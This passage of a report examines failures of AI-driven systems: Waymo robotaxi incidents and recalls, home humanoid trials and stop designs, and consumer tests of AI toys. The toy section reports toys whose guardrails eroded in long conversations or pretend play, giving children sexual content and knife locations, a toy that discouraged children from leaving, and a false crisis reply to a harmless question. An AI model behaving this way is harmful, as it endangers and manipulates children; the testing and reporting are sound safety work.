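Another weakness of remote assistance is that many cars may need help at once. In December 2025, a fire cut the power to part of San Francisco, and Waymo taxis stalled at dark traffic lights. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), from the news aggregator HeadTopics. Waymo shut down the service, and its staff or contractors had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

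A power cut could overwhelm Waymo's remote staff. If each of its 3,000 cars sends one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about 25 of the 70 or so staff on duty are busy at any moment, so almost no car has to wait. But 70 people can answer only 140 questions a minute. If, within a few minutes, 1,000 cars reach junctions where the traffic lights are out and each needs an answer before it can proceed, the last car waits about seven minutes. If it needs another answer at each such junction, it will cross roughly one every seven minutes until the power returns.

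The usual estimate assumes that cars ask questions independently, but a power cut makes cars across the whole district ask at once. Tripling the staff would still leave the last car waiting for more than two minutes. The stalled cars also block each other and the people sent to retrieve them. Improving the model is more effective than adding staff, because a car that can treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop does not need to ask. Operators can also withdraw cars from an affected area before they stall.

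HeadTopics does not explain whether the San Francisco cars were waiting for answers or had stopped because they could not interpret the lights. Either way, their fallback was to stop in the road, which is safe for one car on a quiet street but not for dozens on an emergency route. A cyberattack or mobile network failure might affect a fleet in a similar way. California has since adopted rules that let emergency officials order driverless cars out of a temporary zone, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

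### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica during school drop-off. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. HeadTopics reports that the car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone.

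Speed at impact matters more than speed on the approach. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so hard braking in the last metre or two removes much of it.

| Speed at contact | Kinetic energy of a 2,200 kg car | Compared with 17 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 64 kJ | 100% |
| 14 mph | 43 kJ | 68% |
| 10 mph | 22 kJ | 35% |
| 6 mph | 8 kJ | 12% |

Only a small part of a car's kinetic energy reaches a child it hits, but that part falls roughly in proportion to the total. Suppose two drivers approach at 17 mph and both brake at 7 m/s², but one hits the child at 14 mph and the other at 6 mph. The car that hits at 6 mph has 82% less kinetic energy on impact. Its driver braked for about 2.3 metres more, a distance a car at 17 mph covers in 0.3 seconds. A computer that reacts 0.3 seconds sooner than a person can therefore turn a serious impact into a minor one.

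Such a comparison assumes the human driver approached at the same speed, though, and NHTSA is investigating whether that speed was right. The investigation covers whether the car drove cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to the speed limits, and what it did after the impact. Under the same assumptions, a driver who approached at 10 mph would have stopped in time, even with the same reaction time as the driver who hit the child at 14 mph. If that reaction time were one second, the car would have stopped about three metres short of the child. Fast reactions make up for some lack of caution, but a driver who anticipates that a child may be behind the double-parked cars depends less on them.

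### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. The water carried it into Salado Creek, and a crew recovered it days later, according to Electrek (2026). Another Waymo car had run into flooding in the city about two weeks before.

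The model had detected the hazard, but the car responded to it wrongly. Slowing down helps near most hazards because it lowers the energy of a collision and gives the car more time to react, but it does little against deep water, which can lift a slow car as easily as a fast one. A 2,200 kg car with a floor area of about 9 square metres begins to float once the water is roughly 25 cm above its underside, if little water has leaked in.

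Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, narrowed their operational design domain rather than changing how they drive. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. These restrictions took effect on the day of the incident, while a permanent software fix was still in development, and worked only if Waymo could predict where and when the water would rise. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May because of extreme weather and further trouble with flooded roads.

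### Closed freeway lanes

Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

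The second cause resembles the school bus defect because in both, the software prioritized a legitimate goal over a more important one. The clusters also illustrate the earlier point about fleets that share one model, since seven cars made the same kind of mistake in one day.

Waymo had restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. In June it installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

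The problem came back in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" and noting that the incidents followed corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo can return to the freeways once it shows the department that its cars detect and respond to such situations.

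Waymo halted freeway service nationwide and filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. As in the Cruise crash, the sensors lost sight of a person the software needed to track.

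### Which part failed

The table assigns each case to the part whose failure mattered most, but some assignments are debatable. For example, the flooded car's decision to slow down could count as a planning error by the model rather than a fallback error.

| Case | Main failure | Other failures | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Fallback: pulled over with a woman under the car | Model lost track of her and braked late; human support connected too late | A monitor detected wheel slip and ended the dragging |
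| School buses, autumn 2025 | Model: a new prediction method made cars drive on | No check blocked the illegal move | Field monitoring found the pattern within weeks |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Human support: wrong answer | Model could not interpret the bus's signals; nothing checked the answer | The car stopped first |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Fallback: cars stalled in the road | Model could not handle the dark lights; crews had to fetch cars by hand | Waymo shut down the service |
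| Santa Monica, January 2026 | Not established: the open question is whether the model approached too fast | None established | Not established |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Fallback: slowed but did not stop | Limits on where the car could drive were too loose | The model detected the water |
| Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026 | Model: missed closures or gave them too little weight | The June remedy did not prevent the November incidents | Not established |

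These cases cannot be used to estimate how often each part fails. Investigators open cases when something has gone wrong, so they rarely examine a fallback that brought a car safely to the kerb. In the earlier illustration, agents gave 45 wrong answers and 44,955 right ones a day. An investigator might examine one of the 45 and would have no reason to look at the others. Counting the failures in the table would make human support look far worse than it is, and the same bias applies to every other safeguard.

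The manufacturer also writes the recall report, including the account of the cause, which investigators may later revise. A fairer sample would include every time a car used its fallback or an agent answered a question, whether or not anything went wrong. Operators could give regulators a random selection of these records, with the camera footage, so that someone outside the company could count how often each safeguard worked.

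## Robots in homes: trials, design limits and incidents

After a robotaxi fails, investigators can examine its logs and a regulator can demand an explanation. There is almost no comparable record of failures for home humanoids, because few of them work in homes yet. A 2026 review of robots' abilities by the research organisation Epoch AI found that companies already use autonomous navigation commercially, for example to deliver food, but do not use robots commercially for most household tasks. The evidence about homes comes from company trials, journalists' visits, product specifications and video clips, which show much more about what the robots can do than about how often they hurt people.

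### Figure's trial in 30 homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published the results of a home trial in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, and had its robot do three chores in them. The robot had learned the chores elsewhere, with different toys, towels and bedding. For each chore, it used the same model version in every home. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes what counted as success.

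| Chore | What the robot had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Fold each towel so that its four corners nearly met, within an inch | 3 minutes per towel |
| Make the bed | Bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and smooth the fabric | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

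A half-made bed counted as a failure, and so did any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety.

Figure compared two models with the same architecture, training settings and data about the three chores. One started from random values. The other, Helix 2.5, had first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Evaluators scored the attempts without knowing which model was controlling the robot. Helix 2.5 completed the whole task in 56% of attempts, and the other model in 9%. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts for Helix 2.5 and a rate of 8.3% for the other model.

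These are company figures, and Gulf News notes that nobody has independently reviewed them. The comparison is still a good one, because only the pretraining differed. The robot's body and physical limits stayed the same while the model's capability changed a great deal, the reverse of the safeguard experiments described earlier, which kept the model and changed what surrounded it.

A 56% success rate is also far too low for daily use. If the robot had that chance of success at each chore, and the outcomes were independent, a household that asked for all three each day would get them all done on about 18% of days (0.56³). According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not a solved problem.

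The trial provides less evidence about safety. The published totals combine safety interventions with dropped towels and missed deadlines, so the 183 failed attempts could include no interventions or many. Even if there were none, by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.7% of attempts, and a household that gave the robot ten chores a day could need somebody to step in every two weeks. The chores were also fairly low-risk. No task involved a knife, a hot drink or a person who needed help, and a robot has few chances to bump into a toddler in a rented home without its usual residents.

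### Tau's cleaners and the person behind them

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends humanoid robots to clean customers' homes. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that the company announced the service in July 2026 as a pilot open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour. After about a month, the robots had cleaned more than 50 homes, according to Euronews (2026).

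Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, citing Reuters, reports that the robot is 1.32 m tall, weighs about 35 kg and can climb stairs. Tau says it can vacuum and mop by itself, but to make a bed, load a dishwasher or scrub a bath, it copies the movements of a remote operator, which sensors transmit to it. With this kind of teleoperation, the operator supplies much of the capability and is also the main safeguard.

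The weakness of this arrangement became clear when a journalist from MIT Technology Review booked a cleaning. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl explained that heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

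This was a common-cause failure, because one overheated device both stopped the robot from working and cut it off from the person supervising it. Stalling is a reasonable fallback on a flat floor, but on stairs it is safe only if the robot can keep its balance without the operator. A 35 kg robot that falls down a flight 3 m high releases about 1,000 joules, and someone may be standing at the bottom.

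In another reported case, a Tau robot did not respond to a person who was trying to stop it until the remote operator stepped in and stopped it. The person next to a robot often notices danger first, and should not need to get a remote operator's attention to stop it. Song (2026), in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, reports that Tau's robots have their microphones disabled, which would prevent them from passing on a shouted "stop". A large button on the robot's body would work without a microphone, a network or an operator, although pressing it means coming within reach of the arms.

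Newsroom America reports only a couple of hundred cleanings by November 2026. If all 200 had ended without an injury, the rule of three would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one visit in 67 causes one. At that upper limit, a household with weekly cleanings would have an injury about every 15 months. The record would also cover only the robot working with its operator, so a customer could not use it to judge how safe the robot will be once Tau removes the operator, the company's long-term aim.

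Teleoperation also reduces customers' privacy. Song reports that cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the visit, that customers cannot opt out, and that Tau may train its models on images in which faces are not blurred. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* adds that Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless a customer requests its deletion, and takes a perpetual licence to use it. The recordings include depth data and every movement the operator commands. Tau needs this material to train a model that can work without an operator.

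### What 1X claims for NEO, and what anyone has tested

NEO, the home humanoid from 1X, is a useful example because 1X describes its safeguards in some detail. Most of that description consists of 1X's own claims, which the table separates from the public evidence.

| Safeguard | What 1X says | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight | 66 pounds (30 kg) | Company specification, easy for a buyer to check |
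| Soft body and tendon drive | Gentle, low-energy movements; head injury score below 250 | Company figure, without the test conditions |
| Covered joints | No point on the surface can pinch | Company claim, easy to check by inspection |
| No-go zones | The robot stays out of rooms the owner marks | Company promise |
| Blocked tasks | No cooking on the first robots, as reported by SMARTmania | One press report |
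| Remote expert | A 1X employee connects only at times the owner has booked | A journalist's test confirmed that employees do the chores, but did not test the limits on access |

The physical limits are the easiest part to assess. Low weight reduces the energy of a collision and limits how hard the robot can push. If its feet grip the floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 30 kg robot can push sideways with about 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15 kg suitcase, before it slips. Low weight does not limit the robot's grip, because a hand can squeeze without pushing against the floor.

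A tendon drive uses motors that pull on cords, as muscles pull on tendons. 1X says it gives NEO low inertia and makes its joints "backdrivable", meaning that someone can push the arm away by hand. Gears explain why this is unusual. When a motor turns a joint through gears, the joint feels the inertia of the motor's rotor multiplied by the square of the gear ratio:

added inertia at the joint = (gear ratio)² × rotor inertia

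The rotor in a shoulder motor might plausibly have an inertia of 0.00005 kg·m². Gearing of 100 to 1 multiplies this by 100², adding 0.5 kg·m² at the shoulder, so a hand half a metre away hits as if it were 2 kg heavier (0.5 ÷ 0.5²). With gearing of 10 to 1, the extra mass is only 0.02 kg. A drive that needs little gearing therefore makes a blow from the arm much lighter, even if the control software malfunctions.

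1X's figure for head injuries uses the head injury criterion, or HIC, which comes from car crash tests. It combines how hard the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = the largest value of (duration in seconds) × (average acceleration in g)^2.5

A steady 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives a Head Injury Criterion score of about 250. American car safety rules allow 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a one-year-old dummy, so a score below 250 would be reassuring. But 1X does not say on its product page which part of NEO struck the dummy or how fast it was moving. These details matter because 1X lists a top speed of 8 metres per second for NEO's hands. If 1 kg moves with the hand, it carries 32 joules at that speed, slightly more than the whole robot does when it walks. The hand also covers 80 cm in a tenth of a second, and hardly any monitor could react in time, so the robot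 has to keep its hands slow whenever somebody is near.

HIC also does not measure the risk of cuts, burns or crushed fingers, or the danger from the battery, which stores 842 watt-hours (about 3 million joules). A soft cover does not protect anyone from a battery fire.

The software safeguards are harder to judge. A no-go zone could keep the robot away from the stairs or out of a nursery, but only if the robot can locate itself accurately, and a zone around the nursery doesn't protect a baby who has crawled out of it. Blocking the robot from cooking prevents some of the worst burns, but a robot that tidies a table may still pick up a full mug of hot tea.

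1X says that NEO's onboard computer handles safety-critical functions as well as perception, reasoning and decisions. The company does not say whether a separate, simpler controller could stop the motors if that computer failed. If NEO has no such controller, it has the problem that moving the Simplex decision module to its own chip was meant to solve.

### Consent to a remote operator

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise in *NEO Home Robot* that NEO will open doors, fetch things and turn off the lights on its own from the first day. For other chores, the owner books the remote sessions described earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tested it in October 2025. 1X has had more than a year to improve the model since that test, but no later independent test has replaced it.

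Booking gives owners more control than Tau's customers have, but the owner's consent does not cover everyone in the home. A cleaner, a visiting friend or a teenager may not know that a session is under way. 1X also lets owners pilot NEO "from anywhere in the world" with a phone and a headset, so the person watching through the cameras could be an absent husband rather than a company employee. A bright light that comes on whenever anybody is connected, and that software cannot switch off, would alert the other people in the room.

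An intruder who took control of a connected home robot could see and hear the household and, unlike someone who hacked a security camera, could also move objects in the home.

### Have customers received NEO?

No public report confirms a delivery to a paying customer. In April 2026, 1X said the robots leaving its factory were going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing. It also said it had sold its first year's production of more than 10,000 robots within five days of the launch, though buyers had paid only a refundable $200 deposit. In October, Market Business News still described customer deliveries as company plans. 1X may have delivered some robots without announcing it, but there is no public field record, and the company has not published what it learned from its internal tests.

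### Why a legged robot cannot simply switch off

The emergency stop on an industrial arm bolted to the floor cuts the power, and brakes then hold the arm in place. Engineers call this a category 0 stop. A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so the same stop makes it collapse.

If a 30 kg robot's legs give way and its centre of mass drops 0.7 m, it reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds and releases the 200 joules mentioned in the first section. If it topples without bending, it can hit anyone within a distance equal to its own height. For a robot as tall as NEO, that distance is 1.7 m, and the head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second.

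If the power is left on, however, arms flailing because of a faulty sensor or bad software may keep striking people for as long as the motors can run.

Digit, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics builds for warehouses, uses a category 1 stop. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors lose power only after the robot has come to rest without falling. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that the earlier third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety.

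A category 1 stop depends on the robot still being able to balance. If the fault is in the balance software, the robot cannot come to rest first, and at some point the stop has to cut the power anyway and let the robot fall. Keeping the stopping function separate from everything else helps. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a separate safety controller on Digit, a simple industrial computer whose safety functions meet performance level d, which means at most one dangerous failure per million hours (see the table in the section on testing). This rating covers only the safety functions, not how often the robot's model will do something that makes a stop necessary.

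Another option is to switch off only part of the robot. An executive at a humanoid maker, interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, says that a robot approaching someone must first recognise them as a person and then power off some of its parts. Cutting power to the arms while the legs keep balancing would stop the arms flailing without making the robot fall. The robot would also drop whatever it was holding, which could injure someone if it were a pan of hot soup.

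The industry uses "cooperative safety" to mean that a robot can share a space with people without a fence. Tech Briefs quotes Melonie Wise, then at Agility, as saying that there were "zero" such humanoids at the time. Agility's Digit 5, introduced in September 2026, is meant to work around people in this way. It watches for people continuously and can move out of the way, stand still or lower itself to a seated position. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner.

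Kneeling is a sensible compromise because it removes most of the energy of a fall before the power goes off. If the centre of mass of a 30 kg robot has only 0.3 m left to drop, instead of 0.7 m, the fall releases about 90 joules instead of 200. But if kneeling takes 1.5 seconds, somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.1 m in that time, so the robot has to detect people from farther away than that. It usually can in a warehouse aisle, but not in a flat where people come through doorways a metre away.

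A more basic problem with using this method in homes is that people are nearly always present, unlike in a warehouse, so a robot that knelt whenever someone appeared would get very little done. Kneeling could also be dangerous, because a robot carrying a hot pan would lower it to a toddler's height. Digit 5 still has to recognise a person from its sensors, so the safeguard depends partly on model capability. A promotional video shows that it can work, but not how often it fails.

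NEO relies more on its low weight and soft body to make a fall less harmful. 1X's product page does not describe what the robot does when it loses power or balance, which buyers with small children would want to know.

### What incident videos can establish

The public record of humanoids hurting people consists mainly of short clips. In 2026 these included a dancing robot that struck a child and another robot that kicked its engineer. The clips show that a humanoid can hit someone standing too close, but the footage alone cannot show why. A robot may repeat a fixed dance routine without checking whether anyone has moved into its path, copy the movements of a person controlling it, or swing a leg out to keep its balance. Only the first would mean that a runtime monitor was missing, and none would necessarily involve an error by an AI model.

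Wise has made a more general point about an earlier video of a humanoid thrashing about, which Tech Briefs cites as an example of how a motor or sensor fault could cause uncontrolled movement. This is an engineer's judgement about a type of failure, not the result of an investigation.

To find the cause of such an incident, an investigator would need the motor commands, the sensor readings, and a record of who or what was in control. People who film a dancing robot usually have none of this, and the robot's maker has little reason to publish it.

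Video clips can't be used to estimate how often humanoids hurt people, because people share surprising videos and rarely post uneventful performances. The number of robots in use is also uncertain. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. He thinks only a few thousand are actually working and most of the rest were bought for entertainment.

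Suppose that 3,000 robots each work four hours a day, a total of 4.4 million hours a year, and that ten injuries appear on video in a year. If people filmed every injury, the rate would be about one per 440,000 hours, or one every 300 years for each robot. If they filmed only a tenth, it would be about one per 44,000 hours, or one every 30 years. Neither rate would apply to a home robot, because a dance show puts a fast-moving machine in front of a crowd, while a home robot folds laundry slowly for a family that may get used to it and stop paying attention.

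Robots in factories work longer hours under better control than those in home trials, but they are kept farther from people. Market Business News reports that an earlier Figure robot worked for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, behind additional barriers and partitions. Even if it injured nobody, the barriers might be the reason, and a family cannot use the same barriers at home.

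### Robot vacuums and lawn mowers

Robot vacuums and lawn mowers provide the closest long-term record, having worked around families and pets for many years. A researcher could look for injuries in the American hospital database described earlier, whose short descriptions sometimes name the product involved, but the count would miss people who did not go to hospital. Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of machines in use and their working hours, which the makers would have to provide.

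Such a rate would help check how people behave around household machines, such as how often children pick them up or sit on them, but it would be much less informative about humanoids. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second carries about 0.2 joules, around 160 times less than a walking NEO, and it stays on the floor when it stops.

A robot mower is a more instructive example because its main hazard is the blade it carries. The mower moves slowly, but a blade tip 10 cm from the centre moves at 26 metres per second when the blade turns 2,500 times a minute. Many robot mowers have a sensor that stops the blade when somebody lifts or tilts the machine. The sensor does not depend on the mower understanding the garden or navigating well. A humanoid can pick up a kitchen knife, but it has no equivalent sensor, because sometimes its owner has asked it to hold a knife.

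## Tests of AI toys

An AI toy is too light and weak to injure a child by itself, so the danger comes from what it says and records. Many cost around $100, so outsiders can test them without the makers' help. They compare finished products that use similar chatbots with different safeguards, but makers seldom disclose enough about the chatbots or the safeguards to explain the results.

### From microphone to speaker

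A talking toy usually works like this:

1. A microphone records the child. Depending on the toy, it records while the child holds down a button, after a wake word such as "Hey Miko", or whenever the toy is on.
2. Speech recognition software, often on a remote server, turns the recording into text.
3. The toy's software sends the text to a general-purpose chatbot, along with the maker's instructions (for example, that the user is five years old) and some of the earlier conversation.
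4. A filter may check the child's question, the chatbot's reply or both, and replace an unsuitable reply with a stock phrase, such as advice to ask a grown-up.
5. A synthetic voice reads the reply aloud.

The maker can add a safeguard at each step, such as a push-to-talk button, stricter instructions, a shorter memory or a better filter. It can also give parents transcripts, alerts, time limits and a switch that turns the chatbot off.

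An error in speech recognition carries through to all the later steps. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025), the annual toy report of the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, describes a small robot called Miko 3 that sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked it to dance, it explained how players in the game taunt each other, which made sense given the mishearing.

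Most of the chatbots were built for adults. Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG identified more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's ChatGPT in March 2026. OpenAI does not let children under 13 use ChatGPT, and Google prohibits the use of Gemini in products for under-18s, yet toy makers use both. PIRG researchers built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes, with little vetting. Toy makers are therefore left with much of the work of making the chatbots safe for small children.

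### PIRG's tests in 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 report, PIRG bought four toys and fully tested three, because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. The three were Miko 3, Curio's stuffed rocket Grok (unrelated to xAI's model of the same name), and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy. The researchers asked where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and brought up sex, drugs, violence and religion. They used both brief exchanges and conversations of ten minutes to an hour, and set the user's age to five on the two toys that allowed it. The toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so Murray and colleagues present the answers as a sample.

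In brief exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge mature topics or refer the child to an adult. They differed more on where to find dangerous household items. Grok gave a location only for plastic bags, Miko 3 gave likely places for bags and matches, and Kumma gave them for bags, matches, knives and pills. Kumma often added that the user should ask an adult.

In longer conversations, Kumma discussed explicit sexual topics and introduced some that the researchers had not raised. Grok kept to its limits, refusing to discuss weapons even in a game about Norse warriors. The researchers were adults who pressed the subject, and they acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. However, a child could easily ask where the knives are.

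In 2026 PIRG tested seven toys, including Grok, Miko 3 and Kumma, with which it held new versions of its earlier conversations. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of the seven failed badly. The GoLabs AI Panda, which costs $120, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, both gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after its bunny failed PIRG's tests in 2025.

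ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that a toy yeti from Ebloma mostly avoided mature subjects but suggested where to find dangerous objects. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, citing PIRG's Maryland branch, reports that all seven toys told users where to find something dangerous. This is a less serious failure than the explicit conversations, because the right answer depends on the child. A ten-year-old who asks for batteries probably needs them for a torch, but a three-year-old might swallow one. Curio markets its rocket for ages 3 to 12, so the toy has to identify which child is asking.

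### Why guardrails weaken in long conversations

The panda and the bunny both treated the user as a child at first and then stopped. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

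A likely reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation. If the maker's instructions are 200 words long and the child and the toy exchange 100 words a minute, the instructions make up only about 6% of the text after half an hour. A chatbot doesn't weigh text by word count, but a long stretch of adult conversation is strong evidence that the user is an adult, which conflicts with the one early sentence saying the user is five.

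The length of each conversation therefore matters as much as the number of questions. A tester might find nothing wrong in 100 five-minute conversations with the bunny, but see failures in all of ten 50-minute conversations, which take the same total time. The rule of three from the section on testing would mislead here, because it assumes that a failure is equally likely at any moment.

Makers can resend the instructions with every question, end the session after 15 minutes, or use a filter that reads each reply on its own. Such a filter works as well in the fortieth minute as in the first, but it can miss a subject that builds up gradually, the weakness Ramnauth and colleagues found in most chatbot safeguards. In 2025, Miko 3 retained almost nothing between questions, which made it a duller companion but left little room for a conversation to drift.

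GoLabs gave its toy panda a long memory, so it could resume a conversation a month later. Once its guardrails had failed, switching it off and on did not restore them, though parents would expect a restart to fix the problem. A teenager's joke conversation in the afternoon could therefore affect what a younger sibling hears at bedtime.

Pretend play can also bypass a toy's guardrails. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology, tested five toys from Amazon in late 2026, and all five failed. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children's AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* reports that most of the toys refused direct questions about sex or violence, but some discussed sex in detail or acted out violent scenes during pretend play. Pretending is a large part of what children do with toys, and a test of only direct questions would have missed these responses.

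*'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (Klein, 2026) reports that an earlier Common Sense Media test of three toys, in January 2026, found 27% of responses unsuitable for children. The testers were looking for problems, so a child having ordinary conversations would probably hear far fewer unsuitable responses. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media judged the toys' safeguards inadequate but still better than those of chatbots for adults, such as Character.ai.

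### NBC's toys and the BBC's bunny

NBC News tested three of Amazon's best-selling AI toys in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Amazon retira juguetes con IA debido a los riesgos de seguridad* (2026), Contixo's Pixie Paw described historical atrocities in graphic detail. Smile's Leizi kept switching from English to Mandarin, and Fitkol's rabbit, sold as an educational toy, misspelled "apple" and "sunshine". A better filter would have stopped Pixie Paw's descriptions, which were accurate but unsuitable. The rabbit's spelling errors seem to come from a lack of capability in the chatbot or the software connected to it, which a filter would not fix.

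In the same month the BBC reported on My Baby Bunny, a plush toy that costs about £75 and is marketed for children as young as three. IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'* describes the conversation. The reporter asked how babies are made, and the toy gave a simple explanation about a sperm and an egg. When the reporter asked how the two meet, it declined to give explicit sexual information. The reporter then asked what "sexual" meant, and the toy apologised for how the reporter was feeling, said "I can't help with killing you" and advised calling the emergency services.

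This was a false stop, in which the toy seems to have answered an ordinary question with a safeguard reply meant for somebody in crisis. Such a reply could frighten a three-year-old. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* reports that the toy apparently misheard the question, while IBTimes UK suggests that its safety system misread the conversation.

Even a good crisis detector would raise mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one remark in 100,000 signals a real crisis, and the detector catches 90% of these but reacts to one harmless remark in 1,000. In 100,000 remarks, it would raise about 100 false alarms and at most one real alarm, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. A child who said 200 things a day would trigger a false alarm about every five days.

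A less sensitive detector would miss some real emergencies. A better remedy is a response that does no harm when the alarm is false. "Let's go and find a grown-up" would suit both a child in danger and one who had asked about babies. An alert to the parent's phone would not frighten the child.

### Children at play

Testers pretend to be children, so their results don't show how real children respond. A University of Cambridge study published in March 2026 was the first to observe children and their parents with an AI toy already on sale, according to SoylentNews. The toy was Gabbo, another Curio product. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) reports that 14 children took part.

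Gabbo did not talk about drugs or tell the children it loved them, but a test with only 14 children is weak evidence of safety. Even if none of them heard anything unsuitable, as many as 19% of children might in a similar session (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05).

The researchers did observe other kinds of problems. Gabbo handled turn-taking badly, and its misunderstandings interrupted the children's games. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot, and asked what to talk about next. No content filter would object to that reply, and an adult who read only the toy's side of the conversation would find nothing wrong with it. To respond well, the toy needed better speech recognition and a model that could notice distress, whereas most of the failures in PIRG's tests called for better safeguards.

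More capable toys could also increase the risk that children become too attached to them. A girl in the study told Gabbo that she loved it, and a boy called it his friend. Cross, who led PIRG's toy tests, thinks explicit answers can be fixed but worries about the toys becoming too good at being a best friend. Some toys have already discouraged children from leaving. In 2025, Miko 3 sometimes responded to a goodbye by making a frightened face or saying it was sad, and when a researcher wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. KERO reports that it no longer did this by 2026.

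Researchers disagree about how much the toy's body adds to this risk. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, told Klein that young children are prone to magical thinking, and that a talking, moving toy may seem more alive to them than a teddy bear. Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, says that children have always loved teddy bears and that psychologists consider this healthy. He thinks the danger lies in what the toy says, and that a chatbot on a private phone is worse because no parent sees the conversation. The Cambridge sessions were too short to settle this, since attachment develops over months.

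### Similar chatbots in different toys

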